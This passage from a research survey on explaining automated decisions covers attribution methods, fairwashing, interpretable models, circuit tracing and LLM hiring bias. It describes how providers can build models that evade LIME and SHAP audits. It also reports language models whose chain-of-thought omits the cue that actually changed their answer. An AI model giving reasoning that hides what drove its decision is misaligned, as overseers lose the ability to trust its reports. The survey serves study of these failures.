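With independent filling, postcode adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whether it comes before or after ethnicity, so it gets 0.5. Ethnicity adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 if it comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 if it comes second, so it gets 0.

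With conditional filling, postcode still adds 0.5 if it comes first, but it adds 1 − 1 = 0 after ethnicity, because the postcode can already be inferred from ethnicity. Its average is 0.25, and the same calculation gives ethnicity 0.25.

A reviewer who saw the first result would correctly conclude that the model does not use ethnicity, since changing ethnicity alone would never change a decision. But if she stopped there, she would miss that the model rejected every minority applicant and nobody else. The second result would give a reviewer reason to investigate discrimination, but she would be wrong to accuse the lender of using ethnicity directly in its model.

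If the lender instead had a model that refused people for their ethnicity and ignored the postcode, every real applicant would get the same decision as before. Conditional filling would again give 0.25 to each input, so it could not distinguish the two models. Independent filling would give 0.5 to ethnicity and 0 to postcode. It distinguishes the models only because it runs them on combinations that never occur, such as a minority applicant from another neighbourhood. A lender could therefore replace the second model with the first and reduce ethnicity's share under independent filling from 0.5 to 0 without changing any real decision.

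Günther and colleagues prove a more general result about two inputs that always have the same value. They show that independent filling, which they describe as the version mainly used in practice, can give uninformative values because a model's behaviour on impossible combinations of inputs can vary freely without changing its predictions on real data.

One option is to score correlated inputs as a group instead of dividing the credit between them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution fails even for very simple functions when a group of inputs is correlated, and reports a positive result for attribution to whole groups. If the loan calculation treats postcode and ethnicity as a single input, the pair gets 0.5 under either way of filling in. The reviewer then knows that the refusal depended on the pair, but she has to test the model to learn which of the two it used.

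Shapley values suit comparative questions, such as why an applicant did worse than the average applicant, but they do not directly show what would have happened if one of her details had been different.

### Counterfactual explanations

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for a small change to the input that reverses the decision. Günther and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals, which come with a guarantee that no smaller change would have worked, from weak ones, which are any case with a different outcome. Practical programs search near the original input until they find such a case, so they produce weak counterfactuals.

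Changing the refused applicant's postcode to 0 is enough to get her the loan, and changing her ethnicity has no effect. But many programs are also designed to favour plausible counterfactuals, meaning ones that resemble real cases. No real applicant combines postcode 0 with ethnicity 1, so such a program may change both inputs. She would then read that she would have got the loan with a different address and a different ethnicity, and could reasonably but wrongly infer that the model had used her ethnicity.

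Counterfactuals help an applicant who wants to know what to change before she reapplies, or what to contest. Anyone with access to the model can easily check a counterfactual by running the altered application.

### The impossibility theorems

An applicant who sees a positive attribution for income may think that more income would have raised her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference is unsafe for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method that is both complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. Linear means that if the model only adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

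The problem appears even with one input. Suppose the model uses only income, the applicant's score is 0.6 and the average score is 0.4. Completeness forces income's attribution to be 0.2, whether the score rises or falls with income at that point. The problem remains with more inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model that combines any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution value.

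They state the consequence in terms of a test that relies only on the attribution. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects some behaviour of the model, such as dependence on an input, when that behaviour is present. Its specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when the behaviour is absent. Both are worst-case guarantees over all the models that might be in use. The theorem is that

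specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. A reviewer who wants a guaranteed 90% chance of catching a model that depends on some input can have at most a 10% guarantee of clearing a model that does not.

The theorem applies only if the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The baseline must also include cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the inputs must take more than a few values. The theorem therefore does not cover the yes/no loan model, where the problem comes from correlation, or linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

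Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows that the values alone could not establish this conclusion, though it does not show that Liu and colleagues were wrong about any particular rule.

The guarantee is for the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the methods do better on real models. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. For a sample of cases, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. They then checked whether the attributions would have given the right answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients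 came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing.

Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and a tester wants to know whether changing one input by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting this, with no false alarms. If ten inputs may vary together, their estimate is roughly 20,000 queries. A developer can easily run that many, but an applicant who has only a refusal letter cannot query the model at all.

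### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the models the recipient considers possible and keep those that would have made the decision she has seen. From these, they keep the ones for which the explanation she received would also be valid. The explanation is informative if this last set is less flexible than the one before it. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can match random labels.

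By this definition, an explanation that only repeats the applicant's score is faithful but uninformative. A plausible story that the lender made up without consulting the model is also uninformative. The results for the standard methods depend on what the recipient already knows about the model.

| Explanation | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is | Uninformative if the model could be |
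|---|---|---|
| Gradient | linear, or smooth with limits on how steep it is and how fast the slope changes | any differentiable function |
| SHAP | a decision tree of limited depth | a decision tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a decision tree of limited depth | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

Strong counterfactuals are informative even for the large classes, because they guarantee the same decision throughout a region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues also show that a gradient explanation can become informative if it comes with a guarantee of local stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* treats instability as an unavoidable result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one. Under the theorem, however, a particular model may still be stable around a particular applicant, but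 somebody has to verify that it is.

They think nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. This applies equally when a developer computes explanations of her own model in good faith. They find it hard to imagine that such methods, in their present form, could be appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including those covered by the European Union's AI Act.

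The conclusion is too strong for the applicant's own question. A weak counterfactual is uninformative under this definition because it gives the decision in only one other case, which leaves a flexible class of models as flexible as before. But that one case may be all the applicant needs. If changing only the postcode reverses her refusal, the refusal depended on the postcode, however complicated the model is. The result is a serious obstacle for an auditor who must judge thousands of refusals, because she needs to know how the model behaves in other cases.

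It is also unclear how many real models count as simple. Günther and colleagues note that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, which would put them among the smoother functions. Their framework shows whether an explanation carries any information but does not yet measure how much, so an auditor may still learn too little from an informative explanation to act on it.

### Fairwashing

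In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue on legal, philosophical and technical grounds against relying on these methods when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. For example, a lender facing an audit may prefer an innocent explanation to a true one. Researchers had already shown that misleading explanations were practical to produce.

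In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined that term for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They showed how a company could answer a complaint with a surrogate, a short list of rules that closely imitates the real model but looks fairer. One of their models used American census data to predict whether people had high incomes, and it predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 13 percentage points apart. They found a surrogate that agreed with this model in 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On data about reoffending in Florida, the racial gap was 17 points in the model and 8 in the surrogate, which agreed with the model in only 74.8% of cases.

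Individual complaints were easier to answer. For each rejected woman they considered in the census data, the researchers found rules that reached the same decision in her case and showed no measured unfairness among people similar to her. A surrogate that had to satisfy a group of complainants was more constrained and tended to fit slightly less well on people outside the group. Complainants who compare their explanations may therefore be harder to mislead.

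LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variations of real cases, and these often look different from anything in the real data. A model can therefore be designed to discriminate in real cases but not in artificial ones, so that the tests miss the discrimination. Slack and colleagues used data on criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants to build such models, which decided the real cases by race or gender alone. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP failed to identify race or gender as important.

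Later work has partly answered this attack. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates the attack to test AXE, a measure of explanation quality, and reports that AXE always gave the correct explanations a better score than the manipulated ones. Auditors can also check whether a surrogate imitates the model much less accurately for one group than for another, although any imperfect surrogate will show some difference.

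None of this rules out fairwashing in general. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. The survey presents this as a limit on what such methods can guarantee, not as a reason to think they are useless in an audit. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors, or groups of users, who pool decisions and explanations and check them for consistency, and prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

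### Choosing among true explanations

A lender can also mislead with true explanations, for example by telling the refused applicant about her income but not about the postcode. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) observes that people misled this way lose the chance to contest an unfair decision, and lists avoiding blame as one motive for choosing such explanations.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking in terms of the counterfactuals a lender's methods can produce and its criterion for ranking them, such as the fewest changed inputs. The lender cherry-picks if it reports any counterfactual other than the top-ranked one. Repeating the procedure and comparing the results may not detect this, because the lender can choose the criterion after seeing the candidates. In one of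 the paper's examples, the counterfactual with the fewest changes alters a woman's gender and income. If the lender claims to prefer the smallest overall distance, the top-ranked counterfactual instead gives her a slightly higher income, a permanent job and one more year of age. Both criteria are reasonable, but only the first reveals the role of gender.

They tested how easily an auditor could detect this, again with census data. The simulated provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the provider's code and checked ten cases would have found nothing wrong. If she had checked a hundred, she would have found eight in which a better counterfactual existed.

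Random variation in the search makes detection even harder. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with different random starting points. In each pair, one run could change any input, while the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. They conclude that detection after the fact is a weak safeguard, and recommend standardised, reproducible procedures that limit the provider's choices.

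An auditor with access to the model can test directly whether an input she suspects, such as gender or postcode, affects its decisions, so she does not always need to prove that the lender cherry-picked its explanation. The lender's choice of explanation does the most damage when she has no access, or when the model relies on a proxy she has not thought to test.

### Use by developers

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that these methods still help developers find errors. A developer has no motive to deceive herself about her own model, and she can test what an explanation suggests. If a saliency map highlights the watermark on an X-ray, she can remove the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. She loses some time if the explanation is wrong, but finding a real error may prevent a misdiagnosis.

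This reply is good but incomplete, because explanations can fail even when the user is honest. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary networks that nobody had rigged, and SHAP still did little better than guessing. To be useful, an explanation has to point to real errors more often than chance would. We have good reason to expect this when the model is linear or otherwise simple. Even in a complex model, the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes to an input, provided the gradient exists. The developer also needs a definite question, such as whether the output changes when the watermark does, so that she can tell whether the explanation was right.

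If a model has only a few inputs, a developer can vary each of them directly instead of using an explanation. Explanations would save the most work on images, which have too many pixels to test in every combination, but the methods did worst on images. However, Bilodeau and colleagues tested individual pixels, and developers usually care about whole regions. The researchers cite methods that blur or mask parts of an image and have done better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on many tasks, but they found no mathematical account of when those methods can be trusted.

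Even a good method gives the developer only hypotheses to test. As Robbins argued about proxies, an explanation with nothing suspicious in it does not rule out a problem with the model.

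## Causal transparency: interpretable models and interventions inside a model

A post-hoc explanation of a refused loan gives a reviewer something to test. She would not need one if the lender used a model she could read herself, such as a short scorecard. If the model is opaque, she can try to look inside it, change the parts that seem to matter and see whether the decision changes. Readable models suit decisions based on tables of data, as in lending and bail. Researchers have developed methods for intervening inside a model mainly for neural networks, including language models.

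### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that institutions should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model in every case, it could replace the model. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right 90% of the time, someone who receives it cannot tell whether her case is in the other 10%.

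An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly while misdescribing how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and then claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race. The loan model raised the same problem with postcode and ethnicity. Outsiders cannot check the COMPAS formula to find out which explanation is right, because its developer keeps it secret.

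Rudin compares COMPAS with a model of three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

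share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where the developer sets λ to the accuracy she would give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a fourth rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Problems like this are hard for computers in general, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

According to Rudin, the three rules make errors at about the same rates as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. With so many factors, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error if clerks mistype 1% of the entries. A judge who reads the three rules can see that they leave out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, so the judge has to account for it, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that.

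Under the first rule, being male explicitly counts against young defendants, so a defence lawyer can challenge it without hiring an expert. The rule's accuracy does not settle whether a court may treat young men differently from young women. Rudin lists gender as an optional input, so someone has to decide whether to include it and can be asked to defend that decision.

Rudin also thinks the market gives developers poor incentives, since a company can profit from a complicated score while a prisoner serves extra years because of a typing error. COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it, so its opacity is a commercial choice. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the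 accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Either rule would let a forum hold the developer to account for choosing an opaque model, even if nobody could explain its individual decisions.

### The cost in accuracy

These rules would have little effect if interpretable models were usually less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income or the number of prior offences. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by using interpretable results to find and correct problems in the data.

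Theory gives a reason to expect small differences in performance between simple models and black boxes. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". If there are enough such models, some may be simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, simpler models exist among the accurate ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further and says that black boxes have no performance advantage. That is too strong as a general claim, because a particular lender's data may not satisfy the assumptions.

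Experiments have found that using interpretable models can reduce accuracy, though often only slightly. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable one was limited. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, a common interpretable type, remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when there is little of it. But it also reports that boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one prediction, generally do better than neural networks on such data. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that some newer neural networks match or beat boosted trees.

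An additive model computes a score such as

score = f₁(income) + f₂(years in the job) + f₃(postcode) + …

A person can plot each function as a curve and see how it affects the score. More accurate versions add functions of two inputs at once, and a model with 40 inputs has 780 possible pairs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that people call such models "glass boxes", but the functions they learn are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what she knows. A model can therefore belong to an interpretable class even if nobody can review it in practice. Koike restricts the function for each pair to a simple bell shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as the unrestricted versions with pairs.

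Developers may also have to spend more time on an interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those designed to keep models short take significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra time because she thinks that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

Her position holds up fairly well for a lender with a table of applicants' details, but a small difference in accuracy can affect many people. If an interpretable model's error rate is one percentage point higher, a million applications will produce 10,000 more wrong decisions. Someone has to judge whether being able to check the model is worth those extra errors, and the lender cannot know whether it faces this choice until it has tried to build an interpretable model.

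The Rashomon effect also affects who is accountable for a refusal. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* points out that equally accurate models can differ dramatically in which inputs matter and in what they predict for individuals. One might refuse the applicant and another accept her. If the lender had several such models available, it has to explain why it chose one that used her postcode over one that did not, because accuracy alone does not justify that choice.

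### Changing the inside of a neural network

Recruitment platforms increasingly use language models to read CVs, which a scorecard cannot do. These neural networks turn text into lists of numbers called activations and pass them through many layers. A researcher can take three steps to find out whether a model uses a candidate's race.

1. She finds a pattern of activations that differs between similar CVs with names associated with different races.
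2. She changes that pattern while the model processes a CV.
3. She compares the new decision with the original one.

The first step shows only that the activations carry information about race, which later layers might not use. If changing the pattern changes the decision, she has evidence that they do use it. If the decision stays the same, the network may still be using the information. Two parts of the network may carry it, so that disabling only one makes no difference. She would have to disable both to find the influence.

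The result can also depend on how the researcher changes the activations. She could set them to zero or replace them with values the model produced for another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tried both on the same neurons (the individual units of a network), and the results disagreed completely. One possible reason for such disagreements is that a neuron may never be at zero in normal use, so forcing it to zero disrupts the network in other ways. A reviewer who reads that some part of a model "caused" a decision therefore needs to know what the researcher replaced that part's activations with.

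### Causal abstraction

Showing that a part of a network matters does not reveal what the part does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, therefore look for a simple algorithm that describes the network's behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a theory of when such a description is faithful. Roughly, changing a step of the algorithm should have the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. The paper uses this theory to describe many existing techniques in common terms, including techniques that replace activations, erase concepts or steer a model's behaviour.

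Suppose a researcher thinks that a lender's neural network follows a two-step algorithm. It first determines whether the applicant lives in a particular neighbourhood, then refuses her if she does or if her income is too low. The researcher has found activations that seem to hold the result of the first step. She takes two applicants with good incomes, one resident of the neighbourhood and one non-resident, and copies those activations from the non-resident's run into the resident's. Under the algorithm, this swap should change the resident's refusal to an approval. If the network now approves the loan, its output matches the algorithm's. She repeats the test with many pairs, and the share of swaps in which the outputs match is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

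A perfect score can still be meaningless. Before making the swap, the researcher needs a rule, called an alignment map, that specifies how the network's activations correspond to the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. They demonstrated this with language models whose weights were still random, using the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The maps reached 100% accuracy even though the untrained models had learned nothing about language.

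A map that powerful can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only linear maps, which are too simple to do so. But the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the network encodes information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways. They see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They also found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so a good score from a simple map is probably some evidence of what a network has learned. A reviewer could ask whoever presents such a score to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores equally well, the score is not evidence of how the trained network decides.

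More than one account of how a model works can pass even strict tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks for which researchers could list the possible explanations. It found many circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* looked for alternative circuits in trained language models from three families. They were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If the same is true of decisions about people, accounts of borderline refusals will be especially uncertain, and these may be the refusals that applicants have most reason to contest.

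How much this matters depends on the question. If every account that passes the tests shows that the postcode affected the refusal, the applicant has no reason to care which neurons carried its influence. An engineer who wants to remove that influence needs to know, because she could alter one circuit and leave in place another that also carries it.

### Circuit tracing and evidence for regulators

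*Circuit Tracing* describes a method for following a language model's computation on a particular piece of text. The researchers first build a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component stands in for the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of the network that process information at each position in the text. They then trace the replacement model's computation and draw the steps as a diagram called an attribution graph. They developed the method on an 18-layer model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain attention, which moves information between positions. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for models whose weights anyone can download, and said the graphs partially reveal the steps the model took.

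The replacement model only approximates the original, so a graph can be wrong about the original, as with any surrogate. Researchers have to test the graph by changing the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. A graph also covers only one piece of text, so an auditor with thousands of refusals would face the same difficulty as with other explanations of single decisions.

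Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether circuits could serve as evidence for a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same tool would file the same description. He studied how GPT-2 small, an old and simple language model, completes sentences about people with names like Mary and John. He varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to disable components and how to measure the effect. He used only options that other researchers had published, and fixed his plan before running the main analysis.

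Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed procedure turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arose and how many components it involved. Two analysts picking combinations at random would have reached different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Mahale's loosest standard for accepting such evidence required 80% of combinations to agree.

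Requiring every analyst to use the same measure of effect reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Differences in circuit size accounted for some of what remained. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, analysts would still have disagreed 27.1% of the time. The disagreement rate for random circuits of equal size was higher, at 38.2%, so the method detects something about the network.

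This is one person's study of one small model on one task. The circuits that survived were an uneven sample, since about half came from a single measure of effect. The study does not show that analysts of larger models would disagree as often, but it does identify a problem for accountability, because a provider that can choose among defensible analyses can pick the one that suits it, as a lender can with counterfactual explanations. A regulator would have to specify the analysis in advance or require the provider to show that the conclusion survives other reasonable choices.

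It is also unclear how much such a statement would help the people in the loan case. An applicant who knows whether a refusal arose in the early or late layers still doesn't know what the refusal depended on. Mahale also tested statements meant for affected people, which put the relevant part of the input first. Even in the simplest version, which had only two possible statements, analysts would have disagreed 39.5% of the time.

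### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Reviewers often have a narrower question than how the whole decision came about, such as whether the model used a candidate's race or gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models do this when screening job candidates, and whether editing the models' activations could stop them. They gave several models real CVs from the information technology sector and changed only the names, to signal whether a candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, and the results are averages over four versions of that instruction.

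In a simple test, interview rates differed between groups by less than 2 percentage points for the four models with downloadable weights. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a culture description from its careers page. The differences rose to as much as 12 points across the models tested. For Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The bias stayed about the same size when they removed the diversity-related language taken from Meta's careers page, which they had suspected might be responsible. The written reasoning of the models they examined never mentioned race or gender.

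To edit the models, they first computed the average activations for inputs associated with each group, using a separate set of artificial examples. The difference between the averages gives a direction along which the groups differ, which they rescaled to a standard length. While the model processed a CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

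Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, v·u is the CV's position along it, and b is the midpoint. For example, if the averages for the two groups were at 2 and 6, a CV at 3 and a CV at 5.5 would both move to 4, and their activations would stay the same in all other directions. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer. An earlier attempt, which set the value along the direction to zero, had severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

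The edit reduced the bias to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, accuracy fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small, 0.48 for Gemma-2, 1.11 for the larger Gemma-3 model and 3.71 for the smaller one. In the settings where the models had not been biased, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

The researchers found the bias without looking inside the models, by changing names and comparing interview rates. The internal edit let them reduce it and also helped them investigate a less obvious case. When they removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network, some models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. This alone does not show that the models inferred race, since colleges also differ in prestige and other respects.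 But the edit, which the researchers had built from examples that signalled race in other ways, reduced this bias too, which is good evidence that the college affected the decisions partly through something the models associate with race. Such a test would be useful to Baum and colleagues' hiring manager, who has to guess whether a college is acting as a proxy.

The evidence is less conclusive about other models and employers. Karvonen and Marks cite a similar attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who reduced racial bias by only about half in two smaller models and found that their edits did not transfer well to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks's own study covers only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts generally lacked the detailed job description that a real employer would provide. Most employers that rent a model from its developer cannot make the edit, because it requires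 access to the model's activations, but they can still run the test with changed names.

The results also weaken an employer's defence that it reasonably believed it was treating candidates fairly. An employer that had used the simple test and instructed the model not to discriminate might reasonably have believed this before published research showed how easily adding the employer's own details can bring the bias back. The developer could be asked why it did not test the model in realistic conditions.

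### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Many refusals result from several people and systems together, so a forum may want to know how much each of them contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to calculate this. They count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some possible change in the other circumstances. The degree of responsibility is then

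1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her voters was decisive, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If she wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has degree 1/6.

Suppose a lender uses a model, a loan officer and a fraud filter to check loan applications, and refuses a loan whenever at least two of the three recommend refusal.

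| Model | Officer | Fraud filter | Officer's degree of responsibility for the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Approve | 1 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 1/2 |
| Refuse | Approve | Refuse | 0 |

In the first row, the applicant would have got the loan if the officer had approved it. In the second, the officer's approval would have changed the outcome only if one of the other checks had also changed, so k is 1.

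This calculation uses the facts as they were, whatever the officer knew. For the degree of blame, Chockler and Halpern take the average of her degrees of responsibility over the situations she considered possible before she acted, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Suppose she knew that the model had recommended refusal and gave the filter a 50% chance of doing the same. If the filter approved, her refusal would have degree 1, and if it refused, 1/2. Her degree of blame is

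0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75

and it stays at 0.75 whatever the filter actually did.

Chockler and Halpern also consider the beliefs that a person ought to have had. For example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Relative to what the doctor believed, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that he should have known the risk from the medical literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs he would then have had, his degree of blame is high. The formula gives a number for each set of beliefs but does not determine which set a court should use. Similarly, if a loan officer never suspected that the model used postcodes, her degree of blame for a refusal based on postcode depends on whether she should have suspected it.

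These numbers are not shares of blame, since each of the six winning voters in the close election has degree 1 and the degrees add up to six. A low degree does not necessarily reduce what someone owes. Chockler and Halpern note that in American tort law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because somebody else also caused the injury, and the victim can sometimes recover the whole loss from one of them. Kiener similarly holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. If courts divided liability by these degrees, a lender could reduce each employee's liability by adding more checks that always agree with the model.

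The definitions also leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgments. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". The fraud filter in the second row has degree 1/2, just like the officer, although nobody can demand reasons from a filter. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that also considers what is normal, since this is known to affect what people call a cause.

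The formula, understood as a measure of criticality, is also useful for describing how inputs affect a decision within a model. In the simplified loan model, changing the applicant's ethnicity alone has no effect, while changing her postcode alone reverses the refusal. The postcode has degree 1 and ethnicity has degree 0. Suppose a different model refuses anyone who either lives in her neighbourhood or banks at the branch there, and she does both. Changing only her postcode or only her branch would not reverse the refusal. A tester who changed one input at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, but the formula gives each a degree of 1/2, because either becomes decisive once the other has changed.

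These numbers show what the lender has to defend, but not whether it was wrong to use the postcode. If the lender says it needed the postcode to predict defaults, a forum can ask it to train a model without the postcode or the branch and report the difference in accuracy. If there is no difference, the lender loses that defence. Even if the new model is less accurate, the lender has to argue that the original model's extra accuracy justifies refusing everyone in one neighbourhood.

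## Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

A lender that uses a language model can ask it for reasons as well as a recommendation. The model might write that the lender should refuse an applicant because her debts are high for her income. This answer looks much more like what a forum asks for than a list of input weights does. It uses ordinary language and names considerations that could justify a refusal, and a reviewer can ask follow-up questions and get replies.

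The text may still not be faithful. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each depending on the prompt and the text so far, so its chain of thought can affect its answer. But the postcode in the prompt can also affect the answer directly, or affect which reasons the model writes, and nothing guarantees that the text will mention it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that a model generates its chain of thought after, alongside or only partly through the computation behind its answer. It cites Anthropic's circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found cases where the written steps supported an answer given in the prompt but did not match the computation. A text can also leave out a correction. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that gave the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should have been 13, and then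 used 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the mistake.

### The planted-cue test

The standard test of whether a chain of thought is faithful has three steps.

1. A researcher asks a model a question and records its answer.
2. She asks again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. If the answer changes to the one the cue suggested, she checks whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

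When a cue changes some of a model's answers, the faithfulness rate is the share of those changed answers for which the model's reasoning mentions the cue. If the cue changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%. A tester uses the same logic when changing only the postcode in a loan application and running a loan model again.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both current at the time, often followed the pattern and chose A. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models' explanations never mentioned the reordering.

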